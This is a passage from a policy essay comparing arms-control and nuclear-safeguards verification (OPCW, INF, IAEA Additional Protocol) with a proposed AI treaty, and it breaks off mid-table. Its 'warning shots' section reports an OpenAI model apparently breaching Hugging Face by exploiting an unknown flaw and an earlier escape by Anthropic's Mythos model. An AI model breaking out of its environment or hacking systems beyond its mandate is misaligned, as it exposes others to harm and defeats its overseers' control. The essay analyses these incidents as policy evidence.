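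A current dispute over Sudan shows that an accusation can lead to sanctions without an inspection. The United States determined in 2025 that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons against a rival paramilitary force. In July 2026 it confirmed a second round of sanctions, demanded immediate inspections and rejected Sudan's national inquiry as a substitute, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). By late November the case had not gone beyond requests for clarification. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, was waiting for the results of Sudan's inquiry and complained that nobody had given her staff detailed information, according to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026).

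Sudan denies the accusation. Its delegation said it had offered to let experts investigate on the ground and Washington had not replied, according to a dispatch from Sudan's state news agency carried by allAfrica, *Aucune preuve documentée à l'appui des accusations contre le pays* (2026). Sudan sat on the Executive Council while the council was considering the case, although African states left it out of their next group of members.

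Governments have preferred improvised missions to challenge inspections. OPCW teams have worked in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom under special decisions or requests for help. These missions show that the organization can investigate without a challenge inspection, but most of them need the host country's consent. The long disuse of challenge inspections may also have left countries unprepared for one. In May 2025, 51 members had not designated an entry point for inspectors and 107 had not supplied information about usable radio frequencies, though the convention requires both. An AI agreement with a 24-hour deadline for access would need such arrangements in place before the first dispute.

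Governments can also skip inspection and use force. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets on April 14, 2018, after reports of a chemical attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Russia, Syria's ally, could not have blocked the request alone. Syria could still have openly refused to admit the inspectors, but that refusal would have been some evidence of a violation.

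### Naming the attacker in Syria

Inspectors can prove that a forbidden act occurred without establishing who did it. OPCW fact-finders in Syria could report that someone had used a chemical weapon, but their mandate did not let them name the culprit. A joint OPCW-UN team had that authority until Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council in late 2017.

Supporters of attribution then moved the decision to a body without vetoes. On June 27, 2018, the OPCW's members easily reached the two-thirds majority needed to approve a British-led proposal for a team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Opponents tried to curb the team that November and lost by 82 votes to 30, according to The Moscow Times (2018). FDD's *OPCW Member States Must Counter Russian Obstruction* (2021) credits the voting rule with allowing the organization to keep working,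 since Russia could delay decisions but not stop them.

The team has issued five reports. Four, the latest in January 2026, identify the Syrian armed forces as responsible, and one identifies Islamic State, according to OPCW (2026). The team also passes its evidence to a UN body that prepares criminal cases.

The response was much weaker than the findings. In April 2021, members suspended Syria's voting and other rights in the organization, but Syria continued to mislead inspectors about its stockpile. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) described 12 years of obstruction and deception. Inspectors gained real access to undeclared sites only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* recounts that the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus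 on July 9, 2026. That day, the council also approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared stockpile, according to Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

Attribution preserved a record that Syria's allies could not erase, and the discoveries after Assad's fall confirmed that record. But attribution did not bring Assad's government into compliance. In the deterrence model, the team raised p but did little to raise r or S.

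The OPCW has taken a more limited role in Ukraine. On three visits, its experts confirmed the presence on the battlefield of CS, a riot-control agent that the convention bans as a method of warfare. The staff later promised technical help for Ukraine's own effort to identify who had used it. The UK government welcomed that promise in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

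Similarly, AI inspectors might prove that a data center ran a forbidden job without knowing whether the government ordered it or a company hid it from the government. Other countries would probably penalize the state if the government ordered the job, but expect it to prosecute those responsible if a company hid it.

### How the INF Treaty ended

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. It had some of the strictest verification of its time. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, and the inspections at both sites ended in 2001.

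From 2014, the US State Department reported every year that Russia was violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with a new cruise missile, according to Russia Matters, a Harvard project. Russia denied it. The treaty had a Special Verification Commission to discuss such disputes, but the two countries were its main parties and it had no neutral judge to settle them. The United States had no right to send inspectors to find the missile, and it would have had to reveal more intelligence to persuade doubters.

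The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty's limits. Withdrawal was a restorative measure in Iklé's sense because it freed the United States to build the same class of missile. But it also ended the restriction, so Russia, which had a head start of several years, no longer had to hide anything.

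The violation was probably not the only reason the treaty ended. Russia Matters also cites new weapons and a shift in Europe's military balance toward NATO as reasons for Russia's dissatisfaction, and the treaty never bound China, which was building many missiles of this type. A penalty less drastic than withdrawal might have preserved the treaty longer, but only if both countries still wanted it.

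### Who could block an AI inspection

Scher and colleagues modeled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which proceed unless a large majority objects. Under their draft, however, an inspection requires the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data centers.

| Design | What starts a challenge inspection | What can stop it |
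|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | One member's request | Three-quarters of the council |
| Scher and colleagues | Consensus of the council | The United States or China alone |
| Variant by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | A majority of a 15-member council | Eight members withholding support |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | An automatic trigger | Left open |

In the variant treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five of the 15 council seats but have no veto. Both drafts require the accused country and the accuser to each approve the inspectors, which could hold up an inspection. Standing lists of approved inspectors would reduce the delay if the parties agreed on the lists in advance.

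Scher and colleagues partly compensate for the American and Chinese vetoes by giving both countries all the data that the treaty's technical body collects, so each can reach its own conclusion if the council is deadlocked. But a conclusion that one country reaches on its own may not persuade others.

Both drafts list the same responses to a violation. The council can demand more monitoring, require a country to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. A country may also take Protective Actions on its own if it has credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence. The country should do so only as a last resort and publish its reasons. The council reviews the action only afterward.

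This is dangerous in combination with the vetoes, because the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites but not a strike on them by the other. A government with an ambiguous alert might then find it easier to attack a site than to inspect it. The evidence standard is meant to prevent this, but the false-alarm example shows how differently two governments can judge the same evidence. Making inspections at least as easy to authorize as force would be safer.

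The drafts also include terms meant to avoid an ending like that of the INF Treaty. A country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice, surrender or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves, and remain subject to Protective Actions afterward. On paper, this makes withdrawal much less attractive. Scher and colleagues concede that the terms would be hard to enforce, and they cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

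Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global monitoring network to address governments' reluctance to accuse each other. It would continuously track power grids, chip exports, cloud services and data that companies volunteer. An anomaly in computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to confront a powerful rival or its allies. Inspectors would also routinely visit the largest facilities and respond to governments' requests.

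Automatic triggers would make inspections less insulting, because the accused country could not blame them on a hostile government. But with the error rates used above, 73 percent of automatic inspections would be false alarms. Requiring two independent signals would reduce that to 13 percent, but would also lower the share of breaches that trigger an inspection from 90 to 81 percent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers for later work. Governments that wanted to avoid inspections would probably focus on that calibration, demanding high thresholds or keeping useful data out of the network.

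A trigger also cannot make a country admit inspectors or make others punish it for refusing. Governments could partly address this by agreeing in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow, as suggested in War on the Rocks. For example, an unanswered alert could automatically bring extra monitoring, and a refusal of access could suspend chip deliveries. Neither step would require a finding of guilt, so both would be easier to apply quickly and to reverse if the alarm proves false. Sanctions and force would still require a political decision, and no domestic-style regulator could order a great power to shut down its data centers.

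## When a breach leads to stronger rules

Syria's chemical attacks led the OPCW's members to give inspectors the new power to name the attacker, whereas Russia's violation of the INF Treaty helped end the treaty. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon's book about how the US government decides which issues to act on, offers a way to explain such differences.

Kingdon described three processes that run largely independently. Officials come to recognize a problem through events and statistics. Specialists develop solutions, often years before anyone asks for them. Elections, public opinion and interest groups change what politicians will support. Major reform becomes possible when a recognized problem, a workable solution and favorable politics coincide. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window, and it may close quickly.

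A breach can lead to stronger rules mainly by showing that the existing rule is failing. It may also shift public opinion, but someone still has to have a better rule ready. More harm does not reliably bring a stronger response. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a collection of cases from other technologies, includes the suspicion that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. The pandemic killed millions, yet the suspicion led to no significant policy changes. Mad cow disease had little to do with genetically modified crops, but it helped turn Europeans against them.

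### Five conditions for an international response

Kingdon studied a single government. An international agreement needs many governments to act together, and comparisons of past crises suggest five conditions that make this more likely:

- An existing institution can bring governments together and draft an agreement.
- The evidence clearly shows what caused the harm.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments' interests are compatible.
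- A workable solution is available.

All five were present when scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Researchers had warned since 1974 that chemicals called CFCs could destroy ozone, and industry had resisted regulation for a decade. The UN Environment Programme already had a negotiating framework in place. The chemical company DuPont, which had developed profitable substitutes, came to support controls. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

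COVID-19 caused far more immediate harm, and the World Health Organization (WHO) already existed. But governments disputed the origin of the virus, and rivalry between the United States and China made cooperation harder. WHO members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one in 2025. The United States did not participate, and the treaty has no direct enforcement powers.

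### Three nuclear accidents

On March 28, 1979, a cooling failure at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted a reactor core. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. After a presidential commission investigated, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body. AI Impacts points out that the accident reinforced an existing trend, since regulation was already getting stricter and utilities had canceled many planned plants.

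Other governments studied the accident but did not seek a treaty, because the United States could fix the failures under its own laws. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later began sending teams to review safety at individual plants, but only at the host country's request.

The explosion at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet Union admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. No treaty had required it to warn its neighbors. On May 21, the IAEA's board asked for experts to draft two conventions based on the agency's existing guidelines (IAEA Bulletin, 1986). Work on those guidelines had begun in 1982 (foreword to IAEA, *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange*, 1985). Governments adopted both conventions on September 26, five months after the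 explosion.

The conventions were probably also quick to negotiate because they required little of countries. Under one, countries must report accidents that could spread radiation across borders. It took effect a month after its adoption and has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The other covers emergency help, but each country decides whether to provide it and on what terms, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. Neither convention set safety standards for reactors or let foreign inspectors into them.

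A third treaty prompted by Chernobyl, the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, does cover reactor safety but has no way to make a country comply. Hibbs (2015), in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, explains that the convention binds members to general principles and has them review each other's reports every three years.

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and reviews compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty, according to Hibbs. The IAEA appears to have weakened its proposals over successive drafts, as Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) reported. The final plan covered 12 areas, from emergency planning to research, but gave the agency no power to enforce safety rules. Canada told the IAEA's board that people would see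 the plan as "timid", according to Claims Journal (2011).

Switzerland tried again in 2013 with an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have required countries to design and build new plants to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, and to apply the same objectives when choosing safety improvements for existing plants. Countries with older reactors, including the United States, feared having to close them because upgrades would be too expensive or impossible. Reactor manufacturers also lobbied their governments to make sure the new rules would not favor competitors' designs.

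In February 2015, the members met to decide on the amendment and agreed to act only by consensus. They could not reach consensus, so they adopted a declaration of principles instead, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). The declaration called for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements at existing plants, which left governments much more discretion than the amendment would have. Russia had wanted compulsory reviews in 2011, but Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* listed it among the amendment's opponents.

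Fukushima had more effect on national policy. The conference's president, Rafael Grossi, said nearly all members with nuclear plants had completed or promised new safety assessments. But some of the governments with the most to lose from binding rules were able to block them.

### Accidents and deliberate violations

Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima were accidents, so they provide limited evidence about breaches. No government wanted a meltdown, so even the Soviet Union could support the conventions that followed Chernobyl. A government that cheats benefits from weak inspections and will probably oppose stronger ones. Reform may therefore be harder after a deliberate breach than it was after these accidents. The accidents also provide little evidence about which rules would expose a country that is hiding something.

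Fukushima also involved a probable breach. In 2010, Japan reported to the other members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety that it had implemented the convention. Hibbs concludes that Japan had apparently fallen short of its duties to keep regulators independent and site plants safely. The convention gained no power to compel compliance even after that failure was exposed.

### India's nuclear test

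In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that used heavy water from the United States. India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, described the test as a peaceful explosion and denied breaking any promise. Canada considered the test a breach and cut off nuclear cooperation.

India's nuclear test showed exporters that a buyer's promise of peaceful use was not enough. Seven countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in 1975 to coordinate their exports. The group they formed, which became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published common guidelines in 1978. Its members could build on a list of sensitive equipment that another committee of exporters had already drawn up. They also did not need India's consent, because a few countries controlled most of the supply.

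In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear program, the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules. Its members would no longer sell reactors or nuclear fuel to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty's five recognized nuclear powers unless they accepted IAEA inspections of all their nuclear activities, a condition India did not meet. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, governments responded by reinforcing export controls, according to New America's *When Force Replaces Frameworks*.

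Ten years later, the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, which it wanted as a strategic partner and a customer for nuclear technology. India kept its weapons but agreed to put its civilian reactors under inspection and continue its moratorium on tests. The group and its rules survived, but India, whose test had prompted them, could now buy reactors.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

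The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, while secretly expanding its own biological weapons program. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not disprove this for years. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

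The United States, Britain and Russia agreed that year to visit each other's biological facilities. The visits ended within a few years because of disputes over access, and Russia never opened its military laboratories. Members of the convention separately negotiated an inspection agreement. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheaters and would expose the secrets of companies and biodefense laboratories.

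The Soviet program was a much clearer treaty violation than India's test, but it did not lead to a lasting inspection system. The convention had no inspection agency that could take on new powers, and negotiators had no reliable way to distinguish weapons work from legitimate research, since both can use the same equipment.

### Comparing the cases

The table applies the five conditions to the nuclear and biological cases. The ratings are rough judgments.

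| Case | Existing institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Compatible interests | Available solution | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | Not tested | Mostly domestic | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Limited | No | Disputed | Non-binding plan and declaration |
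| India's test | Partly | Yes | No | Among suppliers | Yes | Suppliers' group |
| Soviet biological weapons | No | Only later | No | Briefly | No | No lasting inspections |

India's 1974 nuclear test led to stronger export controls even though it caused no direct harm abroad. The risk that other countries would copy India was enough to make the countries that supplied nuclear technology act, and they could do so as a small group. Export controls are easier to strengthen than inspections, which usually need the consent of the country that might cheat.

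These ratings were made in hindsight, and once governments have signed a treaty, it is easy to conclude that their interests were compatible all along. The cases are also famous, not a representative sample. The conditions are therefore more useful for checking what is missing before a crisis than for predicting what will happen after one.

Governments may not repair controls even after a major breach. New America argues that they used to respond to nuclear crises by trying to rebuild or strengthen controls, as they did after North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. It finds no such effort after controls on Iran collapsed.

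### Two centuries of corporate scandals

Financial regulation provides a much larger sample. Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018), in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, searched newspapers, histories and legal records from 26 countries for the years 1800 to 2015. They counted corporate misconduct as a scandal if it caused a public outcry and had serious consequences for investors or other outsiders. They found 2,244 scandals and 1,081 new regulations, mainly on accounting and investor protection.

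They then tested whether scandals in the previous three years helped predict a new regulation, after accounting for earlier regulations, national income, inflation and lasting differences between countries. They also ran the test in reverse, to see whether new regulations helped predict a scandal. The table shows how the estimated probability of each event changed when a country had at least one scandal, or at least one new regulation, in each of the previous three years, compared with none.

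| In each of the previous three years | Probability of a new scandal | Probability of a new regulation |
|---|---|---|
| At least one scandal | +31 percentage points | +6 percentage points |
| At least one new regulation | +12 percentage points | +13 percentage points |

Hail and colleagues found that scandals tended to precede regulation, but the effect was modest. Past regulation predicted new regulation better than past scandals did. New rules also tended to be followed by more scandals, and they found no evidence that regulation reduced misconduct.

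Recorded misconduct may rise after new rules take effect for several reasons. Regulators may enforce the rules poorly, companies may move their misconduct into areas the rules do not cover, or the rules may have unintended effects. Regulation can also expose conduct that previously went unpunished. The United States banned bribery of foreign officials in 1977, after scandals involving companies such as Lockheed. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought eight cases under the law in its first 10 years and more than 50 in its first 20. A rising number of cases may therefore mean that a law is working. Similarly, a new duty to report AI incidents could increase the number of known breaches even if companies became more careful.

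Scandals significantly predicted regulation after 1945 but not before. When Hail and colleagues looked only at 1970 onward, they found that neither scandals nor regulation predicted the other. They suggest that scandals had become too common for the test to detect a pattern, since Britain had only six years without one in that period. Scandals predicted regulation more strongly in emerging markets than in developed ones.

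These correlations do not prove that scandals caused the rules. The main test also records only whether a country adopted at least one regulation in a given year, so a minor reporting rule counts as much as a new enforcement agency. It therefore shows little about which reforms were strong or how many reforms governments later weakened.

### The dispute over AI warning shots

In AI policy, a warning shot is an incident that alerts people to a larger danger while they can still prevent it. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect such an incident to bring regulation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats this as an open research question and calls for historical studies of what leads to effective change.

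The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 revived the debate. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some experts had long thought governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organization Apollo Research, said the breach should be a wake-up call. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge doubted that the breach alone would prompt regulation, but thought the accumulating evidence could persuade regulators. Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that the breach came only months after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials by finding weaknesses in widely used software.

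Elmore (2025), founder of the advocacy group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* that an incident changes little unless people already understand what it means. Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power failure and another a software update, and much of the public has lost interest by the time investigators find the real cause. For Elmore, an effective warning shot has to quickly confirm a danger that people were prepared to recognize and point to an obvious next step, so advocates have to do most of their work before the incident.

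A comment on Elmore's essay quotes a related objection from the writer Gwern. A warning shot does little damage, almost by definition, so people can conclude either that they narrowly escaped disaster or that the danger was exaggerated. Companies can also patch the immediate fault and treat the matter as closed.

Earlier AI incidents support the skeptics. The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, written in August 2026, reports that Chinese state hackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of a hacking campaign that became public in November 2025. Another attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Neither incident led to much action in Washington. After the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, leaders of a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that it preserve its records.

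*What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that much of the difference came from how the companies presented the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly stressed the importance of their own incidents, whereas Anthropic had disclosed an earlier escape by Mythos deep in a 244-page document. The essay acknowledges that the difference could also be explained by the seriousness of OpenAI's breach, in which the model found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw. If presentation matters as much as the essay suggests, companies have considerable influence over which incidents lead to reform, and mandatory reporting would reduce that influence.

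People who agreed that the breach was serious disagreed about the solution. Kahn and Forlini reported that Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory safety tests and incident reports. Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because leading American models refused to analyze the attack, so its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted defenders to have unrestricted open models. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expected governments to restrict such models.

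### Why a frightening incident may not slow a race

Even if an incident convinces everyone that AI is dangerous, rivals may keep racing, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues using game theory. A simplified version shows why. Suppose one of two developers will build a powerful system first and win a prize worth V. The system causes a disaster with probability q₁ if the first developer builds it and q₂ if the rival does. A disaster destroys the prize and costs each of them D, whoever caused it. The first developer's advantage from winning the race rather than losing it is

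(1 − q₁)V + (q₂ − q₁)D.

If both systems are equally risky, the second term is zero, so an incident that makes a disaster seem twice as bad doesn't change the developer's incentive to win. If the developer believes its own system is safer, the second term is positive, and the incident gives the developer a stronger reason to race. Many developers might believe this at the same time.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that an incident matters only if it leads to measures that change developers' payoffs, such as making them liable for harm or requiring them to share their profits. A verified pause would also change the choice, because the paper's formula assumes that someone will build the system. Suppose that either developer's system would carry a 10 percent risk of disaster and that a pause is worth zero to each. If the harm from a disaster equals five times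 the prize, V, winning the race is worth 0.9V − 0.5V, or 0.4V, so a developer confident of winning prefers to race. If an incident convinces both that the harm would be 20 times the prize, winning is worth 0.9V − 2V, or −1.1V, and both prefer the pause. But losing the race would be even worse, at −2V, so a developer that expects its rival to cheat would still race.

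## How nuclear inspections changed after Iraq's secret program

After Iraq deliberately cheated, other governments still agreed on much stronger inspections. While the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its export rules, the IAEA spent six years changing what its inspectors look for and where they may go. Those changes have been in place for decades, long enough to judge how well they work, and Iran has tested them hardest.

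### What inspectors checked before 1991

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each country signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement and declares its material and facilities. Inspectors then compare each facility's books with their own measurements. For any period,

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

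If a fuel plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 50, ships 40 and ends with 109, 1 kilogram is unaccounted for. Measurement error may explain the gap, and inspectors use seals and cameras to help rule out theft. This accounting can expose diversion from a declared stock but not a secret second stock, because it covers only material the country has declared. For the same reason, compute accounting at declared data centers can't reveal a secret one.

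Before 1991, inspectors also judged each facility separately rather than assessing the country as a whole. On routine visits, they could go only to agreed points inside declared facilities. Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to the ones they were inspecting, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010), a history from Brookhaven National Laboratory. Inspectors knew little about nuclear activities elsewhere in the country.

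Ordinary inspections did not expose Iraq's secret program. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up any nuclear weapons work and let inspectors go wherever they asked. Within months, inspectors found that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium that it had never declared. In July, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors condemned Iraq for breaking its safeguards agreement.

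### What the board changed without a new treaty

The safeguards agreements already covered all of a country's nuclear material, so the IAEA's board decided that inspectors should check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. It first requested this check in September 1991, for South Africa, which had just joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1993, South Africa's president disclosed that the country had secretly built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them.

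In 1992, the board also set an earlier deadline for countries to submit the design of a new nuclear facility. The design had normally been due 180 days before nuclear material arrived, by which time the building could be almost finished. Under the new rule, known as modified Code 3.1, countries send it as soon as they decide to build. The rule is part of the technical arrangements attached to each safeguards agreement, so countries could adopt it without ratifying a treaty.

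Inspectors still needed to know where to look. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, told the board in December 1991 that no inspectorate could search a whole country without leads. He wanted to use news reports and intelligence from governments. He acknowledged that some governments could supply false information for their own purposes, but thought that refusing all government intelligence would be a worse mistake.

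### North Korea refuses

The board soon had to apply these decisions to North Korea, which, unlike Iraq, had not just lost a war. North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and IAEA staff found that their samples did not match its account of how much plutonium it had separated. Satellite images from a member government showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. Samples of the waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had really made.

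The IAEA requested a special inspection in North Korea. Such inspections go beyond routine visits and are used when a country's information is inadequate. On February 25, 1993, the IAEA's board called access "essential and urgent". North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On April 1, the board found that the IAEA could not verify that North Korea had kept its nuclear material out of weapons, and reported this to the Security Council.

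North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production but put off the full accounting for years, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 before inspectors had reached the waste sites. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The reforms had helped staff detect the discrepancy, locate the evidence with outside intelligence and win the board's support, but they could not get inspectors into the sites.

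### Programme 93+2

At the end of 1993, IAEA staff began Programme 93+2, a review they planned to finish in two years. They divided their proposals into measures the existing agreements allowed and measures that would need countries' consent. The board received the proposals in February 1995 and approved the overall aim of detecting undeclared nuclear work. The table lists these measures alongside the earlier decisions.

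| Change | Date | New consent needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors check that declarations are complete | From 1991 | No |
| Countries report new facilities when they decide to build them | 1992 | Only to amend technical arrangements |
| Staff assess each country as a whole | From 1995 | No |
| Inspectors take environmental samples at places they already visit | From 1995 | No |
| Countries declare much more, and inspectors can visit more places | 1997 | Yes, from each country |

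The last row became the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the board approved in May 1997. Negotiators finished it quickly because IAEA staff had given them a fairly complete draft, according to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010). The staff had spent years on legal studies, field trials and consultations before formal talks began, so in Kingdon's terms, they had a solution ready while governments still remembered the problem.

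### Why governments chose one new agreement

Governments could have granted the new powers through several legal routes. They chose a single document so that every country would accept the same terms and interpret them the same way, according to a passage from the Brookhaven history quoted in Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014). A new agreement also let them avoid a long and possibly fruitless argument over which powers the IAEA already had.

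But the argument has continued. Laura Rockwood, formerly the IAEA's head safeguards lawyer, interprets the original authority broadly. Supporters of that view point out that the governments drafting the model agreement rejected a proposal to limit inspections to the material a country reported. Special inspections would also make little sense if inspectors could never go beyond declared sites.

Arms Control Law, a legal blog, takes the narrower view, relying on the Brookhaven finding that IAEA staff and governments either wanted explicit new authority or were ready to assume they needed it. The Brookhaven history is more cautious. It says some board decisions suggest that the IAEA might already have had the authority, but that the Protocol's existence suggests otherwise, at least politically.

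The broad reading seems stronger on the duty to look for undeclared material, because the board asked for that in South Africa and North Korea before anyone had drafted a protocol. The narrow reading is stronger on the practical tools, because a right to complete declarations does not by itself give an inspector a list of centrifuge workshops or a routine way to enter them. A separate agreement made the new powers clear, but countries could decline to sign it.

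### What the Additional Protocol added

Under the Protocol, a country declares much more than its nuclear material. Its declaration covers uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle even when it involves no nuclear material, and factories that make key equipment such as centrifuge parts. The country also describes every building on a nuclear site, reports exports of specialized equipment, and outlines its plans for the next ten years. Analysts can then look for inconsistencies, such as a centrifuge factory in a country that has declared no enrichment.

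The Protocol lets inspectors follow up through "complementary access". They may visit any place on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. This closes the gap that Iraq exploited, because inspectors can now enter neighboring buildings. Elsewhere, the IAEA usually has to ask the country to explain a discrepancy before sending anyone. It may not use the visits to check every declaration mechanically, and the host country can shield commercial secrets that are irrelevant to the question.

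The Protocol also allows inspectors to ask to take environmental samples at places the country never declared. They wipe a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the uranium isotopes in the particles the cloth picked up. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, so a particle with 60 percent is strong evidence of enrichment. If the country cannot provide access to the location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in some other way, such as at a neighboring site.

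Particles of nuclear material can remain detectable for many years, even after a cleanup. Inspectors looking for a secret AI training run would lack this advantage, because the run leaves no comparable residue once its operator has wiped the drives and moved the chips.

### Who has accepted the Protocol

At the end of 2024, Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 188 countries without nuclear weapons. Of these, 137 had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, 47 had only the agreement, and four had neither. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines brought a Protocol into force in 2025, and Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, according to an EU statement (2026). That makes 140 countries with a Protocol in force, or 74 percent. Six nuclear-armed countries have their own versions,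 which brings the total to 146.

A Protocol does not give the IAEA full confidence as soon as it enters into force. At the end of 2025, 138 countries had both agreements in force, but the IAEA had concluded for only 75 of them that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. It was still evaluating whether the other 63 had undeclared material, so it could give assurance only about what they had declared. Ukraine lost the broader conclusion because the war stopped inspectors from verifying some material, although the EU said the IAEA had found nothing suspicious there.

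The IAEA will not certify that a country without an Additional Protocol in force has no undeclared nuclear material. It still looks for signs of such material, but considers its tools there too limited to rule it out.

Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria were among the countries that had not signed an Additional Protocol by 2024. Algeria signed in 2018 but had not brought its Protocol into force by May 2024, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Membership, Safeguards Agreements, and Additional Protocols*. Most of the other countries outside the Protocol have little or no nuclear industry, so their absence matters less.

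The holdouts' objections concern fairness as well as secrecy. Brazil opposes turning a voluntary measure into the standard for everyone, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website. Egypt has long resisted new nuclear obligations while Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hiroshima for Peace also records the objection that nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm, so they have no standing to ask others for more.

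South Africa and Russia want every country to join the Protocol but describe it as voluntary, and Russia rejects any attempt to impose it. In 2023, the IAEA's members declared that joining was each country's "sovereign decision". The EU, by contrast, treats the safeguards agreement and the Protocol together as the current standard of verification.

### Iran's on-and-off acceptance

Iran signed the Protocol in December 2003, after inspectors learned of undeclared enrichment and plutonium work there. It never brought the Protocol into force, but applied it voluntarily for two periods. The table combines dates from an IAEA report (2025) with the agency's later accounts of its access.

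| Period | Protocol | What inspectors could visit |
|---|---|---|
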